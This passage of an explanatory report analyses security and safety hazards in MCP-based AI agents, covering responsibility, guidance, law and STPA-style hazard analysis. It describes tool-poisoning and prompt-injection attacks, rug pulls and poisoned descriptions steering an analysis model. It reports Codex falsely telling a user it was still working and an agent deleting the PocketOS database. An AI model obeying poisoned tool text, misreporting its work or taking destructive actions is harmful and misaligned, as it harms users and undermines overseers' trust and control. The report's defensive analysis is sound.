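But deepset's comparison with other outside services fails in one respect. A dishonest weather service can give an ordinary program the wrong forecast, but it can't normally make the same company's email program send a message. A weather tool's description can cause an agent to send one, because the model reads it alongside the email tool. The deployer may trust the server only to report the weather, but a setting that marks the whole server as trusted doesn't allow for that distinction. Deployers also usually vet a server only once, even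 though it can change afterwards.

Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that nobody at any layer takes responsibility for agent security. They interpret LangChain's replies as leaving validation to the model's provider, although the sentences they quote don't mention model providers. The five reports also concerned different faults, so the refusals don't all address the same issue. Their stronger argument is that every framework they tested depended on the model to resist poisoned text, and they know of no provider that contractually guarantees that resistance.

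### Who should repair a bug?

Public bug reports show the same disagreement. Chen and colleagues looked at what users and developers wanted done about the 255 bugs between model and harness in their study. In 168 cases (66%), users submitted a change to the harness or blamed it, alone or together with the model. They blamed only the model in seven. Developers accepted a change to the harness in 62 cases and blamed the model in 39. In 116 cases, the largest group, they joined the discussion but did not say clearly where the fix belonged, and in 38 no developer responded.

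Users submitted changes to the harness for 114 of the bugs. Developers merged changes for 43 and explicitly blamed the model in four other cases. The remaining 67 had no clear outcome.

These figures exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Users can write code for an open-source harness but can't retrain the model, so they naturally propose changes to the harness. For LangChain and CrewAI, the researchers included only reports that already had a proposed code change. The 116 unclear cases also include some where developers asked for more information, which is not a refusal to take responsibility. Only 19 cases were direct conflicts, where users wanted a harness change and developers blamed the model.

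The developers' answers depended on the type of bug. The table below groups Chen and colleagues' eight categories into three.

| What the model did, or what went wrong | Bugs | Harness change accepted | Developers blamed the model | No clear place for a fix | No response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected arguments, message formats or tool names | 122 | 45 (37%) | 10 (8%) | 50 | 17 |
| Ignored instructions or false statements | 87 | 12 (14%) | 27 (31%) | 35 | 13 |
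| Empty replies, overlong context or a weak harness interface | 46 | 5 (11%) | 2 (4%) | 31 | 8 |

Written rules are most common in the first group. A harness developer can compare a call with its expected form, see which side broke the rule and add a check. When a model doesn't follow an instruction written in ordinary language, developers often have no precise rule to test against, and they were more likely to leave the problem to whoever trains the model.

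One user reported that Codex had overwritten their changes to a file. The user suggested that the harness record the file's version and check it before applying the model's edits. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this approach and that the model had to improve. In another case, Codex told a user it was still working after its turn had ended. A user asked for a notice whenever a run stops unexpectedly, and the developer said there was little to do except train the model better.

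Such a notice seems possible, since the harness can detect when a turn has ended. OpenAI also makes both Codex and the models it normally runs. When one company makes both sides of a boundary, it is responsible for the problem, but it still has to decide which team will fix it.

### The dispute over MCP's local transport

In April 2026, a security company and the maintainers of MCP disagreed publicly about whether a hazard belonged to the protocol or to the products built on it. An application can connect to an MCP server over the internet or run one on the same computer. To start a local server, the application runs a command from its configuration, then exchanges text with the server through standard input and output (STDIO). Anyone who can change that configuration can therefore choose what the computer runs.

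OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a systemic vulnerability in MCP. The official development kits for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust all behave this way, so developers who build on them inherit the risk. OX reported more than 30 problems to individual projects. Its page lists ten vulnerability entries, with three marked as patched, one marked with a warning and six marked only as reported. OX argues that changing the kits, for example to run only commands on an approved list, would protect every product that uses them.

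Anthropic declined to change the design. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes its reply that local servers work this way and that the design is a "secure default". According to OX, Anthropic also said that developers are responsible for cleaning the inputs. The FastMCP project, which makes a library for building MCP servers, replied that the specification calls for starting a program in this way. LangChain said that the application's author must check untrusted inputs. TechTalks' *Anthropic's MCP vulnerability* reports that Microsoft also called the behaviour expected, and gives the maintainers' reasoning that a universal standard should not restrict what developers can run.

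Some security specialists agreed with the maintainers. *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (Hirschberg, 2026) compares MCP with ordinary programming tools. When a developer downloads a project and opens it in the editor VS Code, six kinds of configuration file can run commands, including one that does so when the developer next installs the project's packages. None of these involves MCP, and all have existed for years.

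The comparison works well when a developer deliberately installs a server, because installing software means agreeing to run somebody else's code. It works less well for products that let an outsider change the configuration through a web page. The developers of those products made a mistake of their own, which supports Anthropic's view of who should check the input. But package installers taking the same risk doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. Attackers have repeatedly spread harmful code through software packages, including the backdoored LiteLLM releases.

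Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, described a possible compromise to TechTalks. The kits would block arbitrary commands by default, and developers could allow them with a setting whose name makes the danger plain. Some existing applications would need an update, and hurried developers might turn the setting on without thinking. But the warning would reach the people who need it, and the maintainers would have to write it only once. OX's case for a safer default is therefore more convincing than its claim that the protocol itself is broken.

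OX's figures for the scale of the problem should be read with caution. It cites more than 150 million downloads, but one developer can download the same package many times. Its figure of up to 200,000 vulnerable installations is an estimate, and OX found about 7,000 servers on the public internet. OX also sells a product that detects the pattern.

OX submitted a harmless test entry to 11 directories where developers look for MCP servers. Nine published it without a security review, GitHub rejected it, and one did not respond. A deployer who assumes that a directory has vetted its servers will often be wrong.

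### What the guidance assigns to each party

The protocol leaves much of the work to whoever implements it. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security advice from the US National Security Agency, quotes MCP's documentation as saying that the protocol cannot itself enforce its security principles. The NSA identifies several decisions that it leaves open:

- **Identity.** An implementer may link a session to a particular user, but doesn't have to.
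- **Roles.** The client and server have no standard way to exchange permissions based on a user's role when they connect.
- **Approval.** A server that a user has already approved can often gain new abilities or reach new data without a fresh request.
- **Tokens.** Authorisation is optional. Where a server uses tokens, the core specification does not require them to expire or say how to revoke them.
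- **Repeated calls.** The protocol doesn't ensure that a repeated request has no further effect, so a payment tool has to recognise duplicates itself.
- **Records.** The specification gives basic advice on logging, and many implementations keep few records or none.

Leaving these decisions open has advantages. A calculator on someone's own laptop doesn't need a login, and requiring one would discourage people from using the standard. Problems arise when somebody later reuses a simple server for sensitive data, which the NSA specifically warns about. The NSA wants clearer specifications, but most of its advice is for the organisations that use MCP and the developers who build clients and servers. It advises them to check arguments against the intended context as well as the schema, isolate each tool, log every call and search their networks for unauthorised servers.

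*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It sorts its advice by stage and names the main audience for each. The design advice is for developers and includes giving each agent a separate identity and adding points where a person can intervene. Developers and vendors are advised to check outside components and keep a list of approved tools and versions. The advice on deployment and daily use is for vendors and operators and includes narrow permissions and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

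The six agencies also recognise that blame can be hard to trace. In their example, several agents jointly approve a payment that turns out to be wrong. Each agent made only part of the decision, and the logs are scattered, so nobody can tell which component or design choice caused the mistake. The agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of risk in advance and, for now, to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out many of the uses that vendors advertise.

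*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls agent security a shared responsibility. It lists five responsible groups but gives some more to do than others. Model developers can anticipate how people will use their models and have continuing work to do against prompt injection. Deployers can isolate agents, limit their access and keep logs. The entry for providers of tools and harnesses only defines the group.

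| Party | NSA | Six agencies | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol maintainers | Clearer specifications | No separate duties | No separate duties |
| Model developers | Little | Training and testing against misuse | Training against injection, and help for safeguards further along the chain |
| Harness developers | Validation, message signing and logs | Agent identity, human control points and logs | Definition only, although it calls the harness a natural point for checks |
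| Tool and server authors | Input checks and isolation | Mostly duties on those who choose the tools | Definition only |
| Deployers | Maintained servers, restricted connections and monitoring | Narrow permissions, approvals and named owners of risk | Isolation, limited access and monitoring |
| Users | Little | Little | Deciding how much access to grant |

The deployer has substantial work in all three columns. This makes sense for choices that only a deployer can make, such as whether an agent needs the payroll files, but less so for the contents of a tool on somebody else's server, which the deployer may be unable to inspect or change. The Forum argues that guidance should match what each party directly controls, so its omission of tool authors is a significant gap.

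### Where the defences are missing

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) assigns responsibility for preventing 49 attacks to parts of the system. Each attack has a primary defence at the earliest point where somebody has enough information and authority to prevent it, and a secondary defence in case the first fails. The six possible locations for these defences are the model, the host application, the client, the server, the network and the supply chain, which includes tool directories.

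Their main example is the rug pull, in which a tool turns harmful after it has been listed in a directory. The directory is the first place to stop one, but it can examine only what the author submits. Only the host application can notice a later change. By this reasoning, the kit maintainers who told Shaikh and Montaruli to rely on the host were describing the second line of defence. The classification also places ordinary tool poisoning in the supply chain, where OX found that most directories published its test entry without review.

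The researchers then judged which of the 49 attacks each of 13 existing defences could address. Coverage was weakest on the network, where ten of the 13 defences addressed none of the attacks and the best addressed half. In the host application, the best defence addressed 38% of the attacks. Most of the defences examine tools and their descriptions, or watch calls as they happen. Rostamzadeh and colleagues suspect that developers put defences where inspection is easy, and that these places often lack the authority to stop an attack.

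The percentages are rough. They show whether a defence is in a position to address an attack, but the researchers did not test whether it would succeed. The paper is also inconsistent in places. According to the text, only one product covers any network attacks, but the table lists three. The paper includes the supply chain among the neglected areas, although the table shows one product, ToolHive, covering every attack there. This may mean a defence exists but few people use it, though the study did not measure use.

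The weak coverage of host applications is the more important result for interface hazards. The host application has access to the user's request, the tool descriptions, the calls and the results, so it is the natural place to detect that a private file is about to reach a public page. However, the classification covers only attacks, so it leaves out failures such as a non-malicious search tool returning only part of its results.

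### What the law assigns

The EU's AI Act (2024) divides duties mainly between providers, who develop an AI system or market it under their own name, and deployers, who use it. Its strictest rules for AI systems apply to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the risks of the whole system, which comes close to making it responsible for hazards that arise between the system's parts. The provider and the suppliers of its tools and components must also agree in writing on what information and technical help the suppliers will give.

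That last rule exempts suppliers who publish their tools under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Many MCP servers are open source, so their suppliers would often not have to give the provider that help. An ordinary calendar assistant would generally fall outside the high-risk rules.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective component makes a product harmful, the injured person can claim full compensation from either the product's manufacturer or the component's. The directive excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product can still be liable for defects in it.

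This helps with divided responsibility, but only for certain kinds of harm. Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. PocketOS could not have claimed for its business records, and a leak of private information is not by itself enough for a claim. For most of the hazards in the first table, the injured party would have to rely on a contract, data protection law or the ordinary law of negligence.

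The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would let people sue the developer of an AI system over a defective design or a missing warning. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. A court might therefore have to decide whether connecting a model to new tools is a substantial modification. If it is, the deployer that connected them would take on much of the developer's liability.

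### Absent, shared or unenforced?

Responsibility for security is mostly assigned, most often to the deployer. Several of the replies Shaikh and Montaruli received named or pointed to another party, such as the host application or the person who installs the server, and the official guidance also names parties. Their description of a vacuum in accountability is therefore too strong for most of the hazards. However, little compels anyone to carry out these responsibilities. MCP makes authorisation optional, the guidance has no penalties, and open-source licences usually disclaim liability.

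The deployer also cannot always prevent these failures. Microsoft's customers apparently could not have protected themselves from EchoLeak, and scanners miss many poisoned tool descriptions.

The hazard behind the PocketOS deletion is better described as shared, since Railway, Cursor and PocketOS could each have prevented the deletion. But sharing a hazard can make each party less careful. Crane had counted on both Cursor's guardrails and a limit on the token, and each safeguard seemed less necessary because the other was supposed to exist.

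No one seems to be responsible for some hazards that involve no attacker. Official and industry guidance is mainly about security, so it barely covers the capped search, where no supplier clearly broke a rule. Combinations that users assemble themselves are similar, because the user may be the only person who knows which tools are present and may have no security training.

The repairs so far suggest that suppliers are more likely to act when they have paying customers and can make the change themselves. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, and Railway extended its deletion delay after a public complaint. A volunteer who maintains a free wrapper has neither the income nor the same pressure, and imposing heavy duties on someone who gave the code away would be hard to justify. A large deployer can pay a supplier to accept some duties in a contract, such as giving notice before a tool's description changes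 or issuing tokens that allow only one kind of action. A small company that relies on free servers usually has no such contract, so its most reliable protection is to give the agent less access.

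## How can these hazards be analysed before deployment?

A company can protect itself by giving an agent less access, but first it has to work out which access is dangerous. Ideally it does this before the agent goes live, when there are no incidents to learn from. Engineers who build aircraft, cars and power stations face the same problem, and some use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for harm caused by interactions between parts.

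### The four steps of STPA

The handbook by Leveson and Thomas explains the method using the automatic brakes of an airliner. An analysis has four steps:

1. The people with a stake in the system list the losses they want to prevent, such as injuries or a leak of sensitive information. The analysts then identify hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions, such as an aircraft leaving the runway. A brake failure is a possible cause of that hazard, not a hazard itself.
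2. The analysts draw a control structure, a diagram that shows each controller, the actions it can take and the feedback it receives. On the airliner, the crew control a brake computer, the computer controls the brakes, and sensors report the speed of the wheels.
3. They take each control action in turn and look for circumstances in which it would create a hazard.
4. They work out what could cause each of these unsafe control actions, and what could stop the system from carrying out a safe one.

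An action is unsafe only in a particular context, since braking is necessary after landing but dangerous during takeoff. The third step covers four types of unsafe control action:

| Type | Example from the brake computer |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take an action that the situation requires | It does not brake after landing |
| The controller takes an action that creates a hazard | It brakes during a normal takeoff |
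| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | It starts to brake too long after touchdown |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | It releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed enough to taxi |

Leveson and Thomas call these four types provably complete, but an analysis that uses them can still be incomplete. If analysts leave a controller out of the diagram, they will not consider what it might do.

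Analysts also list an unsafe action even if a safeguard exists to stop it, because the safeguard might fail. The founder of PocketOS had counted on two safeguards to prevent the deletion of its database, and both failed.

A common cause identified in the fourth step is that a controller has wrong information about what it controls. Mars Polar Lander's software probably cut the engines because it had stored a false touchdown signal. In *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to AI and point out that a system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. They provide prompts to help analysts think of causes specific to AI, but only for a simple control loop, and leave systems with several agents to later work.

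### From a private appointment to two rules

Doshi and colleagues use a shortened version of STPA on their calendar agent, whose notification email revealed the user's medical appointment to coworkers. They start by identifying the people the agent affects and what those people value, then define harm to each value as a loss. For each loss, they ask which agent behaviour could cause it and whether the loss is important enough to address. This produces two requirements, which they rewrite as rules that software can check.

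| | First path | Second path |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | The user | The other people invited to an event |
| What they value | Privacy | Timely communication |
| Loss | Private information leaks | They learn of a change late |
| Requirement | Notification emails contain only essential event details, and no private information unless the user authorises it | The agent promptly tells all other attendees when it changes an event |
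| Checkable rule | Event details are private to people not invited, anything derived from them is at least as private, and an email must exclude data private to its recipient | One email to every attendee must directly follow each change to an event |

A model may follow the requirements most of the time, but software cannot verify that an email contains only "essential" details. Software can check who was invited to an event, whether data from that event went into an email, and the order in which calls were made. In the example, the colleague was not invited to the medical appointment, so nothing derived from it may go into an email to that colleague, even if the wording looks harmless. The first rule is a form of information-flow control, and the second concerns the order of calls.

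Doshi and colleagues then propose four levels of enforcement:

- A **blocklist** contains flows that the software always refuses, such as private data going into an email.
- A **mustlist** contains flows that have to happen, such as the emails after a change.
- An **allowlist** contains flows that need no approval, such as the first notification to each attendee.
- **Confirmation** leaves the decision to the user, for example on whether an email may include private information.

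Software outside the agent would intercept every tool call and apply these levels, so the model could not skip them. The developer would choose how strict to be. They could block all email once the agent has listed the calendar, hide unrelated events from the model before it writes, allow only emails based on approved templates, or ask the user only about recipients outside the company. Blocking all email seems to conflict with the second rule, because an agent that has to list events to find a clash could then never send the notifications the rule requires.

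The published example omits two parts of a full STPA: the control structure and the review of the four types of unsafe control action. The paper also mentions dangers that neither rule addresses, such as moving an important meeting or deleting an event. These gaps are understandable in a five-page proposal, but a developer who copied the two rules would not have a safe calendar agent.

### What the Alloy check covered

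Doshi and colleagues tested their rules in Alloy, a language for describing a system in formal logic. They described the tools, the messages between them and the steps an agent could take, and labelled each message for confidentiality and trustworthiness. They defined a leak as any step in which private data reaches a tool not authorised to have it. Alloy's analyser then searched for sequences of steps that contained a leak.

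Without any policies, the analyser quickly found unsafe sequences of actions, including one that put private data into an external email. With the policies in place, it found none. It still found useful sequences, such as creating an event, rescheduling it and emailing the participants without leaking anything, so the policies were not preventing leaks simply by blocking every action.

The search covered every sequence up to a fixed size, so it would have missed a leak that needed a longer one. The larger limitation is that the researchers checked a description of an agent, not a working one. No language model wrote an email, and no real MCP server supplied a label. The analyser assumed the labels were correct, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a calendar tool marked the medical appointment as public.

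Doshi and colleagues want MCP to require each tool to supply these labels, which would cover what the tool can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. A label could also be "unsure", which might trigger a question to the user. They think a company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but that an open market would need trusted vendors or some form of certification. The analysis depends heavily on the labels being accurate. The trading tool's developer described an approval step that the code did not contain, and a developer could mislabel a tool just as easily.

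The approach also favours narrow agents. Doshi and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents are hard to secure because their wide scope makes it hard to write precise safety requirements. Many of the assistants people want are general-purpose. Doshi and colleagues have not yet built the software that would intercept calls, so there is no evidence of how often it would interrupt users or block ordinary work.

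### Threat models, benchmarks and tests from known faults

Threat modelling starts with an attacker instead of a loss. Huang and colleagues divided the MCP ecosystem into five components: the host with its client, the model, the MCP server, external data stores and the authorisation server. They examined each component with STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They identified 57 threats.

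They ranked the threats with DREAD, which scores how much damage an attack would do, how reliably and easily an attacker could carry it out, how many users it would affect and how easy the weakness is to discover. Tool poisoning scored 46.5 out of 50, so they tested seven MCP clients against it. Five of the seven had no static validation, meaning they did not check text from a server before the model read it.

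The exercise started from a general worry and produced a ranked list, then a finding about real products. But the scores are judgments, and the researchers assumed an adversary who runs or has taken over a server, whereas the calendar leak has no adversary. The heading "information disclosure" might lead an alert analyst to think of the leak, but a list organised by component gives little reason to consider the listing tool and the email tool together.

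An attack benchmark, such as Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of poisoned tool descriptions, measures how often particular attacks succeed, which a threat model cannot do. Developers can also rerun it whenever the model changes. However, a benchmark contains only the attacks somebody thought to include. This is partly why the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had performed so well in their inventors' tests.

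Developers can also write tests based on known faults. For example, once someone has reported that a note-storage server returns nothing for paths with an underscore, developers can easily check other servers for the same fault. The published collections of MCP faults contain hundreds of such reports. Tests can also be based on documentation. Singh and colleagues took this approach in their audit of scientific tools and found silent failures that needed no attacker. Automated tests such as *ChainFuzzer* can look for dangerous combinations of tools.

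| Method | Starting point | Published result | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Losses that people want to prevent | Two rules for the calendar agent | Losses and controllers that the analysts leave out |
| Threat modelling by component | What an attacker could do to each part | 57 threats to MCP | Accidents, and harm that needs two harmless parts |
| Attack benchmark | Known attacks | 22.9% success for poisoned descriptions across 18 models | New attacks, and accidents |
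| Tests from known faults | Bug reports and documentation | 91 silent failures in scientific tools | Faults that nobody has noticed or suspected |

The first row is weaker evidence than the others because Doshi and colleagues chose the medical appointment to illustrate their method. The example shows how STPA handles a leak that the analysts already have in mind, but not whether STPA would have found it.

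*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test because it did not start from a known accident. It used public documents to describe a typical AI company that uses a coding agent internally, then analysed that company with STPA and two related methods. One concern was that monitoring that takes 30 minutes may be too slow for an agent that can change code much faster; the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. The documents also named someone who could expand an agent's deployment but nobody who could cut it back, though companies may have given somebody that authority without publishing it. Testing the model alone would not reveal either problem.

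### Evidence from trains, cars and nuclear power

In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison made up to then, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, along with many others, and cost much less. Studies by other researchers have had more mixed results.

The usual alternatives are fault tree analysis (FTA) and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FTA, analysts start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. In FMEA, they list the ways each component could fail and trace the effects upwards through the system. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students used all three methods to write software safety requirements. They worked in three groups of seven, and each group used a different method on each of three systems: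 train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system.

| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| FTA | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced about a third more requirements than FMEA and took about a quarter longer. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated what they call "recall" by dividing each method's count of requirements by the total from all three methods. This does not measure the share of real requirements that each method found, and a method that generated many trivial requirements would score well. The results come from only nine group reports, three for each method. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two-hour sessions and might have needed more time.

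Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found a smaller difference. One researcher analysed a car's collision avoidance system with STPA, and another analysed it with FMEA without having seen the STPA results. STPA gave 22 hazards and FMEA gave 21. The paper reports 13 shared hazards and nine unique to STPA, but its detailed list shows 11 unique to STPA. The numbers differ because two STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards. Eight hazards were unique to FMEA, which contradicts the handbook's claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do.

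STPA found five hazards that the researchers classified as involving interactions between components, the group most relevant to interface hazards. FMEA found three of the same five. Leveson's theory predicts a difference in this direction, but a gap of two hazards between two analysts is weak support. STPA also gave more detailed causes, including delayed and missing signals. However, FMEA ranks risks by multiplying scores for severity, probability and ease of detection. STPA has no equivalent step, so it gives a team with limited time less help in deciding what to fix first.

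The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tried STPA with 59 of its staff in seminars and workshops. Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, reports that the participants found real flaws in control systems that teams using older methods had overlooked. This is not independent evidence, because Thomas ran the trial and co-wrote the STPA handbook. The NRC staff who wrote part of the report were more cautious, noting that the result depends on the competence of the analysts and that the NRC had no criteria for judging it.

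The sessions gave participants only a basic familiarity with STPA. A full training class takes 80 hours, and Thomas recommends that an experienced facilitator guide each project. The analysis also needs people who know the different parts of the system. A nuclear regulator can meet these requirements, but a small company setting up a calendar assistant probably can't, and the experts it would need work for its suppliers.

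Combining methods may be the best use of limited time. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that FMEA and STPA complemented each other. The Electric Power Research Institute also sponsored a comparison of six methods, described to the NRC, in which no single method was sufficient.

### Analysis with the help of language models

Much of the work in STPA is repetitive. Analysts have to check each control action in the diagram against four types of unsafe action, so a diagram with 40 actions has 160 combinations. A language model can write a first draft of the analysis for all of them in minutes.

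Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that divides the work between a model and ordinary software. The model writes the losses, hazards and control structure. The software then creates a blank entry for each combination of control action and type of unsafe action, and the model has to fill it with an unsafe action or explain why none applies. This prevents the model from skipping a combination. The software can't correct a control structure that omits a controller, because it creates entries only for the controllers the model has listed.

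Models from five vendors listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. A longer list isn't necessarily better, since a person has to review it. At five minutes each, 183 would take about 15 hours. Tetteh and colleagues describe typical faults in analyses by language models. A model may cite a safety standard that does not apply or does not exist, or write a constraint too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Their tool checks for faults like these and will not produce a PDF or send an email until someone has fixed them or given a written reason for an exception.

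The researchers also had the tool analyse its own design, to see whether it would arrive at the 29 principles they had written for it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 26 of the principles, and a weaker pair of models covered 15. A program counted a principle as covered if certain wording appeared in the analysis, so the test measured whether the models raised a subject, not whether their reasoning was sound. In an earlier run, the tool had appeared to reach full coverage, but the researchers could not reproduce this when they repeated the test with fixed settings, which is a good reason not to rely on a single run.

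An analysis tool of this kind also has interface hazards. Tetteh and colleagues recognise that someone could tamper with a system's description to steer the analysis. If the tool read the descriptions of an agent's MCP tools, for example, a poisoned description might cause the model to report no hazards. For now, language models seem useful for drafting and for checking that analysts have considered every combination, but a person still has to check the control structure and decide which hazards are real.

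### Analyse first, or learn from use?

The case for analysing hazards before deployment is clearest when the harm is irreversible. If an agent reveals a user's medical appointment to colleagues, no later fix can restore the user's privacy. Some developers prefer to deploy an agent and fix problems as they arise, but early analysis can take less work because a design is easier to change before other people depend on it. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting STPA before there is a detailed design.

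The argument for trial use is that analysts cannot predict every hazard. They would probably not have listed the sequence in which Lobstar Wilde lost its record of a gift in a session reset and then gave the gift away. Few would have predicted that a model would take the year on a computer's clock as evidence that the internet was not real. Analysts also disagree about which hazards exist. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that others working from the same documents would plausibly have found different ones.

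An analysis applies only to the version examined, and agents also change after release. A supplier can replace the model, a server's author can rewrite a tool description, and a user can connect another server. Even if the software stays the same, routine work can weaken safeguards, for example through confirmation fatigue. Carlucci and colleagues therefore want companies to keep checking whether their controls work.

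But people learn from use only if they notice that something has gone wrong. A scientist who receives only 1,000 of 10,000 rows may never find out. Trials are also poor at revealing rare failures. If an agent completes 300 trial runs without harm, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would fail about 100 times in 10,000 tasks. The people harmed by a failed trial, such as the user's colleagues or customers, may not have agreed to take part.

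Much of the disagreement is about where to run the trial. Few people would object to testing a calendar agent on invented appointments and dummy email accounts, where mistakes do no harm. Six government agencies similarly advise limiting agents to low-risk tasks for now. But the trial has to be contained, which Anthropic's supposedly simulated cybersecurity tests were not. Testers therefore need to analyse at least what the agent can reach before they run it.

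Supporters of STPA do not regard it as a one-off exercise. Leveson and Thomas suggest using its results to choose warning signs that people can watch for during operation. With AI agents, it is hard to know when to repeat the analysis. Doshi and colleagues' Alloy result holds only for the tools they described, so a developer who adds another tool has to update the description and run the search again. The search may be quick, but somebody has to know that the tools have changed, and an MCP server does not always send a notification when they do.
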